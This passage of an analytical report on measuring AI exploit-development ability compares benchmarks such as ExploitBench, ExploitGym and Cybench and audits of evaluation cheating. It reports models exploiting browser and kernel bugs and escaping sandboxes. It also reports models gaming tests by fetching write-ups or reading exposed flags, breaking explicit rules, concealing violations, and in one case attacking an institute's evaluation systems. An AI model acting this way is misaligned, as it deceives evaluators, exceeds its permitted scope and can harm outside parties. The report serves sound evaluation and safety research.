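Fewer tests isolate the first step, finding the bug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 confirmed bugs in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, to measure how well a model discovers flaws in large codebases. GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 79.1%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Because every task contains a known bug, even this test leaves out cases where there is nothing to find.

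### How the choice of bugs changes the answer

In an early test on real flaws in 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the public description of each flaw, but only 7% without the descriptions. These results suggested that AI could already exploit most known vulnerabilities but could hardly find any itself.

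CVE-Bench followed in 2025 with 40 flaws in web applications, all rated "critical" in severity. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) An agent succeeds if it causes one of eight kinds of damage, such as reading a private database or logging in as an administrator. The best of the first agents tested exploited up to 13% of the flaws.

The difference between 87% and 13% is too large to be due to chance, even with such small samples. The 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 96% for 13 successes out of 15, and about 5% to 26% for five out of 40. The agents and test conditions differed somewhat, but the choice of bugs is the more likely explanation. Researchers who assemble a small set by hand tend to pick flaws that are easy to install, reproduce and check, and these are often easy to exploit too. Choosing by severity rating reduces this bias, because the rating reflects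 how much damage a flaw allows and only partly how hard it is to exploit.

Models have since come to solve most of CVE-Bench. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*, a page that collects published results, lists a pass@1 of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, citing OpenAI's system card for the model. By September, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its internal CTF set together because both were saturated.

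Models scored far below 90% on another web test. In November 2026 BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reported results on 100 private web tasks in which the agent gets no source code or hints and must complete all four stages of an attack. Claude Opus 5 came first with 22, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 12. BB Arena sells similar tasks as training data, so it has an interest in showing that models find them hard. Even so, the choice of test greatly changes how good AI appears to be at attacking websites.

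### Where models stalled in Chrome's engine

Most tests on real software record only whether the model succeeded, so they don't show which step stopped it. Lee built ExploitBench to identify that step for bugs in V8. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the benchmark's 41 bugs. The agent receives the source code, a short description and the patch, so it doesn't need to find the bug, but it isn't given an input that triggers the bug. It has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one tool call.

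The 16 steps fall into five groups. The agent takes two steps to reach the patched code and three to trigger the bug. It takes four more to gain control inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory that limits the damage from a flaw. It then takes five to reach memory outside the sandbox and two to take over what the program does, ending with arbitrary code execution. A grading program sets random challenges that only a real exploit can meet, and the exploit must pass three rounds in a row.

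In May 2026, the best of three attempts on each bug gave these results:

| Model (number of bugs out of 41) | Reached the patched code | Triggered the bug | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
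| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is not very informative because the patch shows the agent where to look. Success drops most sharply at the sandbox escape. The eight publicly available models gained control inside the sandbox 54 times and got out twice. Mythos Preview got out on 21 of 35 bugs, so the sandbox often stopped it too. Its success rates from one column to the next are 90%, 95%, 60% and 86%, which multiply to a final 44%, or 18 of 41 bugs. Cheng and colleagues report a higher final count of 21 because they include a second set of runs, in which the harness added prompts to encourage the model or tell it to finish.

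The table also shows that doing well at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. GPT-5.5 triggered more bugs than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained control inside the sandbox on fewer, yet it was the only public model to get outside the sandbox. Kimi K2.6 triggered more bugs than GLM 5.1 but never gained control on any of them. A single pass-or-fail mark for code execution would have given GPT-5.5 and seven other models the same score of zero, despite their very different abilities.

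More turns would probably not have helped the public models much, because failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left rather than clustering at the limit. When Lee added encouraging prompts, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but escaped it on one instead of two. In Lee's experiments with OpenAI's own scaffold, it reached arbitrary code execution on one bug. Public models got furthest with flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, and made little progress with flaws in V8's optimising compilers. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types.

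ExploitBench does not test everything a real attack requires. It leaves out the process sandbox that surrounds V8 in the full browser, and Lee did not measure whether an exploit works on an unknown version or avoids detection by security software. It is still much closer to a real target than a puzzle is, and specialists had underestimated what was possible on it. On one bug, Mythos Preview carried out an approach that Lee and the creator of an earlier exploit had dismissed as too complex.

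Models got further within months. In June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output. In September, it reported ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for Sol, 70% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's scoring is more generous than the public leaderboard's. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard averages the share of steps completed across attempts. OpenAI counts every step that a model completes in any of five attempts, and gives full credit for a bug once the model runs arbitrary code.

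A model that never escapes the sandbox can complete at most nine of the 16 steps, or 56%. To average 78.5%, Sol must have escaped on at least 21 of the 41 bugs, and Opus 5 must have escaped on at least 13. Astra scored 100%, which requires arbitrary code execution on all 41, although OpenAI found a case where it used a different old bug that it remembered. On a version of the test with bugs from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0%.

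### From a crash to code execution

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is similar but includes far more bugs and gives less detail about each attempt. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent receives an input that already triggers the bug, along with the source code and a description. The agent must turn the resulting crash into unauthorised code execution and use that to read a secret flag freshly generated by the test system. Another AI agent then reads the transcript to check that the exploit used the intended bug.

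In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the usual defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
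| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first column allows an unusually direct comparison between triggering bugs and exploiting them, because those 520 bugs come mainly from CyberGym. GPT-5.5 triggered 82% of the bugs in CyberGym but exploited only 14% of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym. For Mythos Preview, the figures are 83% and 21%. Some of the bugs don't allow code execution, and the two tests set different limits on time and computing, but neither is likely to explain a gap this large.

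The weaker models lost a larger share of their exploits when Wang and colleagues switched on defences. Mythos Preview kept 29%, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. In one run, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and achieved code execution on the normal version, but the exploit failed against the standard defences. A puzzle with few defences can therefore overstate a model's ability to exploit hardened software, by an amount that varies between models.

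In these tests, the models also had to judge whether a bug was exploitable, which CTF puzzles don't require. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and the transcripts show that it often gave up early after deciding that the bug was not exploitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave up early for this reason. The models may sometimes have been right, but a CTF puzzle always has a solution, so a player always has reason to keep trying.

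The scores would have been much higher if ExploitGym had not checked which bug the agent used. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through an unintended route, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them that way. Most often the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. In rarer cases it gave up on the original bug and looked for others. These runs count as failures under ExploitGym's rules, but they are some evidence that the models can find flaws. They also show that when a test checks only for the flag, a model can get credit for exploiting one bug when it exploited another, easier one.

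The two leading models switched order on kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times and Mythos Preview 12 times. The kernel is a particularly hard target because many programs share its memory and attacks often depend on timing that nobody can fully control. How models rank on ordinary programs evidently doesn't reliably predict how they rank on operating systems.

Scores have risen since then, though more slowly than on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, Astra had reached 42.4%, Mythos 5.1 30.4%, Sol 30.3%, Mythos 5 28.4% and Opus 5 22.0%. Part of the rise may be due to new test conditions, because the later figures for OpenAI's models come from a revised set of 869 tasks with a limit on output instead of time. Epoch AI estimates that about 65% of the tasks are solvable, which would mean Astra solved about two-thirds of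 the solvable tasks.

### From a patch to an exploit

The patch for an N-day shows an attacker roughly where the flaw is, which is some of the same help that a CTF designer gives a player. The attacker can then skip the search, so for N-days it matters less that CTF tasks leave out the finding step.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far models could get toward a working exploit when starting from a security patch. The first set was 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the source code change, the component name, the severity rating, and the engine versions from before and after the fix. The researchers removed Mozilla's own test for the bug from each patch because it could have shown the model how to trigger the flaw. The second set was 21 patches for the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish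 the kernel's source code, so the model had to work from compiled files and Microsoft's short public notices.

Each model had three attempts at every bug. The researchers measured crashes and working exploits separately, with the company's usual safeguards switched off:

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, 18 patches: crash | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox engine, 18 patches: working exploit | 2 | 8 |
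| Windows kernel, 21 patches: crash | 15 | 18 |
| Windows kernel, 21 patches: full control of the machine | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are close on crashes, so a test like CyberGym would show only a modest difference between them, but they are far apart on exploits. In several of the Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 built the separate abilities an attacker needs, such as reading and changing the kernel's memory, but couldn't chain them together to take control of the machine. A test that awarded a flag for any one of those abilities would have scored it much closer to Mythos Preview.

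Models also differ in how reliably they trigger the same bug. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts per Firefox bug, Mythos Preview caused the crash every time for seven of the 18 bugs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. This inconsistency may not matter to attackers who can retry as often as they like, but a test that allows one attempt per task can make a model look unable to do something it does half the time.

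Human judgements of exploitability did not hold up well. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that was rated "unlikely". Only that last result refutes a rating, because triggering a bug doesn't show that it can be exploited.

For anyone who has to install patches, the speed and cost of producing exploits matter as much as the number produced. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes are public in its source code before they reach users, and the median gap for these bugs was 19 days. In a 2020 analysis that the researchers cite, the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or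 about $2,000 each.

These figures cover only one part of an attack. The Firefox tests again used the engine on its own, and the Windows exploits require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic was also testing its own models. However, the Windows bugs date from after the models' training data ends, so Mythos Preview is unlikely to have seen solutions to them.

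### Whether general ability makes up for the difference

A CTF score could predict real exploitation well even though the puzzles leave out half the steps, because better coding and reasoning help with both the puzzles and the missing steps. An agent that reads code more accurately, remembers what it has tried and recovers from its mistakes will solve more puzzles, and will probably also trigger more bugs and build better exploits. If most progress comes from such general gains, a developer can use the puzzle score as an indicator of how well the agent handles the missing steps.

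Some evidence supports this view. When OpenAI first said that Astra might be at the Critical level, it reported that the model had advanced in agentic coding and cybersecurity at the same time. OpenAI's CTF set became too easy at about the same stage as CVE-Bench, which consists of real web flaws. Nearly every measure in this field has risen over several generations of models.

Among models of the same generation, the pattern is much weaker. OpenAI's launch table compares five leading models on ExploitGym and on several tests of ordinary programming. Opus 5 comes second of the five on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but last on ExploitGym. The rank correlation with ExploitGym is 0.1 for DeepSWE, 0.6 for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and −0.5 for the main version of FrontierCode, another coding test. Five models are far too few to establish any of these values, and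 the coding scores for two of the models come from versions of those models with more safeguards. But the figures don't support the idea that the current model that is best at programming is also the best at writing exploits.

Two models can also score similarly on one security skill and very differently on another. Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench, fairly close to Sol's 78.5%. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), Opus 5 scored 12.5% and Sol scored 55.9%. Part of that gap could come from refusals or from a test set-up that suited Sol, OpenAI's model, better. Reverse engineering is one of the largest categories in CTF test sets, so which of these two models looks more dangerous could easily depend on the mix of puzzles in a set.

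Even if CTF and exploitation scores move in the same direction, a gap between them remains. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, as reproduced by the security vendor Penligent, were 96.7% on CTF tasks and 33.7% on ExploitGym. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged the model better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. A developer could not have learned this from the CTF score alone.

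Puzzle scores may be more useful as an early warning than as a measurement. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was already solving the Cybench puzzles almost without fail, yet according to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models at the time could barely develop exploits even with most defences off. Working exploits came in April, with Mythos Preview. The puzzle score would have been a correct warning that they were only months away, but this is a single case, and nobody could have predicted from the score which model would produce them first.

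## Flags obtained without solving the task

A CTF score counts correct flags, so it measures hacking skill only if the agent got each flag by solving the task. An agent can get flags in at least two other ways. It can search the web for a write-up, a walkthrough of the solution that contest players often post after an event, or it can read the flag from the test environment, for example in a file the evaluators forgot to remove. In the library website puzzle, the agent might find a blog post containing the flag, or a second copy of the source code in which nobody had replaced the flag with a dummy string. It would still score 1, just as if it had exploited the login page.

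Researchers usually call such shortcuts cheating, though the word doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators intend a task to measure and what they have built. By this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking any stated rule, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood about the task.

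### Why automatic scoring misses shortcuts

The program that marks a CTF task checks only the submitted string. Adding a simple check on the agent's commands hardly helps. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, an August 2026 study of 1,435 attempts, tested a check that found the command that first revealed the flag and used keywords to judge whether it looked like a shortcut. The check raised an alarm for 29.0% of the flags obtained without a real solution and 28.2% of those obtained with a real attack.

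The check fails because the same command can be a legitimate step in one puzzle and a shortcut in another. Printing the readable text inside a program is an ordinary first step in reverse engineering, but it can also reveal a flag that the designer failed to hide. Totals for a whole run, such as how often the agent used each tool, were not much more informative. To tell the cases apart, someone has to read through the transcript, which records each of the agent's actions and its result in order. Transcripts often run to more than a hundred messages, so evaluators usually give them to another language model and have people check the doubtful ones.

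### An audit of 22 models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind on Cybench. The researchers work at Dreadnode, a security company, and ran the tests on its software. They gave 22 models from seven developers the 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Thirteen of these tasks are cryptography puzzles and none involves binary exploitation, so the results provide little evidence about the skill that matters most for browsers and operating systems. Each agent had a command line and web search tools, and could work for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

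Each model attempted every task under three conditions. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. A "standard" instruction told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test infrastructure. A "severe" instruction listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with a correct flag.

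This produced 1,518 transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for cheating, and a program then searched for patterns Claude might have missed. Claude looked again wherever the two disagreed, and a human reviewer settled any remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues left out 23 transcripts because Grok 4.20, when given the standard instruction, mostly stopped without attempting the tasks.

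The pass rate is the share of tasks with a correct flag, while the solve rate counts only those that also show no sign of cheating. A third measure counts the tasks on which a model tried to cheat, whether or not it got the flag.

| All models | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Correct flags | 210 | 204 | 185 |
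| Correct flags with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Average pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Average solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

At baseline, 37.1% of the correct flags involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The cheating involved web search in 161 of the 167 tasks where a model attempted it. Some models searched only after long honest effort. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on a web puzzle before it looked for a write-up, found the idea it was missing and used it to finish the attack. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 gave up on a reverse engineering puzzle after about 37 messages, downloaded the organisers' solutions and submitted the flag it found in them.

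Between the baseline and the severe instruction, the number of tasks with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number with attempts to read the flag from the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still obtained at least one flag by cheating under the severe instruction. In seven tasks, a model referred to the instruction in its reasoning and broke it anyway. For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up, noted that it should not read it, and fetched it about 80 messages later.

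### What a model's solve rate means

GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate relative to its solve rate. At baseline it got ten flags, a pass rate of 43%, but only two were clean, a solve rate of 9%. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. The results for the same model under the other two conditions suggest a different reading:

| Correct flags out of 23 (clean ones in brackets) | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
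|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (9) | 13 (12) | 9 (9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |

When the prompt told GPT-5.4 not to cheat, it solved nine tasks cleanly, compared with two at baseline, so it had often looked up answers that it could have worked out. Opus 4.8 shows this even more clearly, because it passed 19 tasks when it cheated frequently and 20 when it didn't cheat at all. The baseline solve rate counts every cheated flag as a failure, so it can understate a model's ability, just as the baseline pass rate can overstate it.

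The solve rates under the two instructions, which average about 35%, are probably the better estimate of actual ability to solve the tasks. By that estimate, the baseline pass rate of 41.5% is too high by about six or seven percentage points, rather than the 15 points between it and the baseline solve rate. The difference matters for safety decisions because a developer who saw only GPT-5.4's two clean solves might have been falsely reassured.

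On some tasks, though, the passes are not evidence of skill. At baseline, models obtained 20 correct flags on three of the cryptography puzzles, and they cheated in all 20 cases. Across all three conditions, models made 195 attempts at these puzzles and solved a puzzle without cheating only once.

Differences between individual models are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimated the effect of chance from cases where a model did not cheat in either of two conditions. The result still changed between pass and fail in 18.9% of those cases. At that rate, two runs of the same model over 23 tasks can easily differ by about four solves. GPT-5.4's rise from two clean solves to nine is larger than that, but its drop from nine to seven under the severe instruction is not. The totals across all models are much more reliable because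 they come from about 500 attempts per condition.

The count of cheating also depends on strict rules, under which a search that named the contest or asked for a write-up counted as cheating even if it returned nothing useful. The search may therefore not have helped the models find some of the 78 flags. At baseline, nobody had told the models that such searches were off limits. The main judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested. Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure its accuracy beforehand, although the later checks should have caught many of its mistakes.

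The audit casts some doubt on the near-perfect Cybench score that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6. Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of the four developers in their study that run cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) reported checking the results for cheating. In their own runs, Opus 4.6 solved at most 17 of the 23 tasks without cheating. Their time limit and scaffold differed from Anthropic's, so this does not show that cheating produced the higher score. If cheating did contribute, inflated puzzle results would explain part of the gap between Opus 4.6's Cybench score and its two Firefox exploits, and a failure of skill to transfer would explain less of it.

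### Why earlier audits found so little

CAISI had searched its own records in late 2025 and found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench logs. The Meerkat study, which Stein, Brown and colleagues published in April 2026, found it in 16 of 464 successful Cybench transcripts, or 3.4%, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. These percentages have different denominators, because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, and the Meerkat researchers divided only by successes. The new audit's figures can be put in both forms:

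| Audit of Cybench runs | Share of all runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.3% | — |
| Meerkat | — | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe instruction | 2.2% | 5.9% |

Even on a comparable basis, the baseline result is about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times Meerkat's, partly because the audits counted different things. CAISI reported only cases in which cheating produced the answer, and people confirmed each one. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI's system gave three language models the known solution to each task and kept cases where their average confidence was at least five out of ten. CAISI calls its figure a lower bound and says failed attempts were much more common. For example, agents often tried to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded.

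CAISI also tested older models. It found that GPT-5 obtained three flags by searching the web and o3 obtained one, while the other models it checked, such as Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, obtained none that way. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode's agents had a search tool.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have kept the cheating rate down in other evaluations. That could apply to the Meerkat transcripts, since their 3.4% rate is fairly close to the 5.9% under the severe instruction. It can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI's Cybench prompts at the time did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

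### Cheating in a government's own tests

Models also try to cheat on tests that aren't old public puzzles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored its own cyber evaluations, in which agents look for flags in simulated environments under stated rules, and published the results in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for the behaviour tried to cheat, by searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the task or probing the evaluation software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). These are similar to the rates that Kouremetis and colleagues found when prompts forbade cheating. Neither group saw a clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

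These figures count attempts, and AISI says that to the best of its knowledge none of them inflated its published scores, because staff read the transcripts before publication. If so, Mythos Preview's 73% on AISI's expert tasks is better evidence of skill than an unaudited score. But both the automatic monitor and the staff may have missed some cases.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative to an audit. AISI found that models did not consistently disclose what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also often uninformative. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

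Models may behave most extremely when a task is impossible. A configuration error made one AISI test unsolvable, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Anthropic has since added a CTF task with no permitted solution to the tests it runs before releasing a model.

### How many flags come from a real attack

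The August 2026 trace study looked for evidence that the agent had carried out an attack, rather than for prohibited actions. It ran six leading models on 240 tasks from four CTF suites and located the first action that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag in each transcript. A flag counted as genuine if it came from the target after the exploit. Language models from two developers judged the transcripts separately. Security researchers then re-examined a sample of 92 without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no exploit was visible.

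Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an attack the agent had carried out. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers accepted, which can be a proper solution, for instance in a cryptography puzzle. The remaining 16.2% had neither an attack nor an accepted derivation behind them.

The share backed by an attack varied by suite:

| Suite | Typical share of flags backed by an attack |
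|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 64% |
| Cybench | 62% |

Cybench's 62% is close to the 63% of baseline flags that Kouremetis and colleagues judged clean largely by coincidence, because the remaining flags mostly had different sources. In their audit, the rest came mainly from runs with web searches. In the trace study, 151 of the unsupported flags had been exposed in the environment, and 17 came from a look-up or from answers remembered from training. The most likely reason for the difference is that the trace study's scaffold had no dedicated search tool.

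When a flag is exposed, the task is often more at fault than the agent. In one Cybench cryptography puzzle, the environment revealed the flag, so all six models recovered it without carrying out the intended attack. This was one of the three puzzles in the Dreadnode audit that produced no honest evidence of skill at baseline. In very easy tasks, reading a file may be the intended solution, and the researchers admit that people can't always tell a simple exploit from a shortcut. The 62% figure for honest solves on Cybench is therefore a rough estimate.

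Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by between 17.4% and 22.6%. The models' scores were close enough that small differences in the size of the drop changed their ranking. Across the four suites combined, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six models. Still, it weakens the case for using CTF scores to compare models, which is the use that needs the fewest assumptions. The same problem appears in the Dreadnode audit, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on ten flags at baseline, but GPT-5.4 had two clean solves and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nine.

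### Whether looking things up should count

Real attackers search the web, which is one reason to let models do the same. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute left internet access on in such tests to match what a capable human attacker could do. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) point out in *CTFusion* that human contest players normally begin by searching for relevant techniques and similar cases. Kouremetis and colleagues also accepted searches for general techniques, and counted only searches for the particular puzzle's solution as illegitimate.

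Agents with web access often look up the answer. When Lee and colleagues added a search tool to an existing agent, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. In eight, the agent used a write-up to solve the challenge, and in the other 63 it copied the flag from a public source. Copying a flag has no equivalent in a real attack, because a string published after an old contest doesn't give an attacker access to anyone's server.

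Using a write-up is closer to what attackers do with N-days, some of which already have a published exploit. An attacker who adapts such an exploit to an unpatched server does real damage, even if someone else devised it. Sonnet 4.6 did something similar when it used a technique from a write-up against the live puzzle. A test of how much a model helps attackers exploit known flaws should therefore allow this kind of research, because a ban would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

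A model can't look up the solution to a zero-day, because nobody has published one for a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI's High and Critical levels both concern zero-day exploits, and solving a puzzle only with the help of a write-up is no evidence that a model could develop such an exploit. An attacker looking for a zero-day could still use general documentation, so a realistic test has to permit some searches and block others. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which agents in cyber evaluations may install software and visit approved sites but not the rest of the web. AISI also now requires a justification for internet access, after agents in one of its tests used it to target real people and organisations.

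Realism is also a weak reason to count shortcuts through the test environment as successes. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, 4.8% of logs contained a success in which the agent had overwhelmed the server with traffic instead of exploiting the specified flaw. That might satisfy a criminal who only wanted the server offline, but it isn't evidence of skill at exploiting the flaw. By contrast, an agent that broke into the evaluation system itself would be attacking real software that nobody had weakened on purpose. That might be better evidence of dangerous ability than solving the puzzle, but the score would count it the same as any other flag.

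## Contamination from published bugs and solutions

A model can also win a flag because it has seen the answer. Contamination is exposure to a test's tasks or answers, either in training or through a search during the test. An auditor can find a search in the transcript, but recalling an answer from training often leaves no record, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models. Checking that a solution came from skill is therefore harder than checking that the agent solved the task.

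### Degrees of exposure

Seeing material related to a test does not always spoil the result. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that prior access counts as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability that the test claims to measure. For a test of exploit development, this depends on what the model saw:

| Seen in training | Example for a browser bug | What a success shows |
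|---|---|---|
| The exact solution | A published exploit for the same bug | Perhaps only that the model can recall or adapt earlier work |
| The patch or advisory | The maintainers' fix and their account of the cause | Skill at building the exploit, with help in understanding the flaw |
| Only similar bugs | Write-ups of older flaws of the same kind | Skill |

A reworded solution belongs in the first row of the table. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model was trained on paraphrased test questions and then matched GPT-4 on the test.

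A model that saw a bug's patch in training gains little from it in ExploitBench, because Lee gives agents the patch anyway. Remembering the patch helps more in ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues withhold it by default.

Human specialists study old exploits for years, and what they learn helps them attack software for which nobody has published a solution. A model that has learned from similar bugs in the same way has the ability that a developer wants to measure. When Wang and colleagues switched on V8's defences, for example, some models got past them with methods that researchers had already published, but the models still had to adapt those methods to the particular bug.

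Familiarity with common templates may raise a model's score even on new problems. Angulo and colleagues point to models that score well on newly written word problems but often fail when the names or numbers change. CTF designers reuse standard tricks, so a model could get better at CTF puzzles without getting better at finding bugs in real software such as a browser.

### Why tests on real bugs have the same problem

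Tests built on real software can be contaminated, as can tests built on old contest puzzles with public write-ups. A real bug usually has a patch, a bug report and an entry in the public catalogue before a researcher can put it in a benchmark. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity as one of the fields where this problem is endemic. Keeping the finished benchmark secret does not help, because the material behind it is already public.

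Some real bugs also have complete public exploits. Wang and colleagues took some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries come with working exploits and detailed write-ups. They reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the bug, but the originals are still online.

Some tests are more exposed than others. Wang and colleagues argue that the difficulty of exploitation partly protects their benchmark, because complete solutions to many of its tasks are not widely available. Solutions to old CTF puzzles are much easier to find. ExploitGym's AI judge also rejects runs that reproduce a known public exploit, though it may miss one that a model has reworked from memory.

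Few evaluators report how they dealt with contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Of the 38 documents included, 5% fully described controls against leaked test items. None fully described controls against leaked source material, which is the main concern for real bugs, and 11% mentioned the issue. The coders often disagreed, so these percentages are rough.

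### OpenAI's test on newer bugs

OpenAI has published the most informative comparison of old and new bugs. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a second version of the test because of concerns about contamination. The second version used 20 high-severity V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

| | ExploitBench | June to August 2026 version |
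|---|---|---|
| Number of V8 bugs | 41 | 20 |
| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| Measure | Share of 16 steps completed across five attempts, with full credit for arbitrary code execution | Rate of arbitrary code execution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

OpenAI's launch table lists a score of 5.5% for Sol on the newer bugs, but OpenAI calls that score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit in a footnote. It also reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits, so 11.5% is probably the better estimate of Sol's ability.

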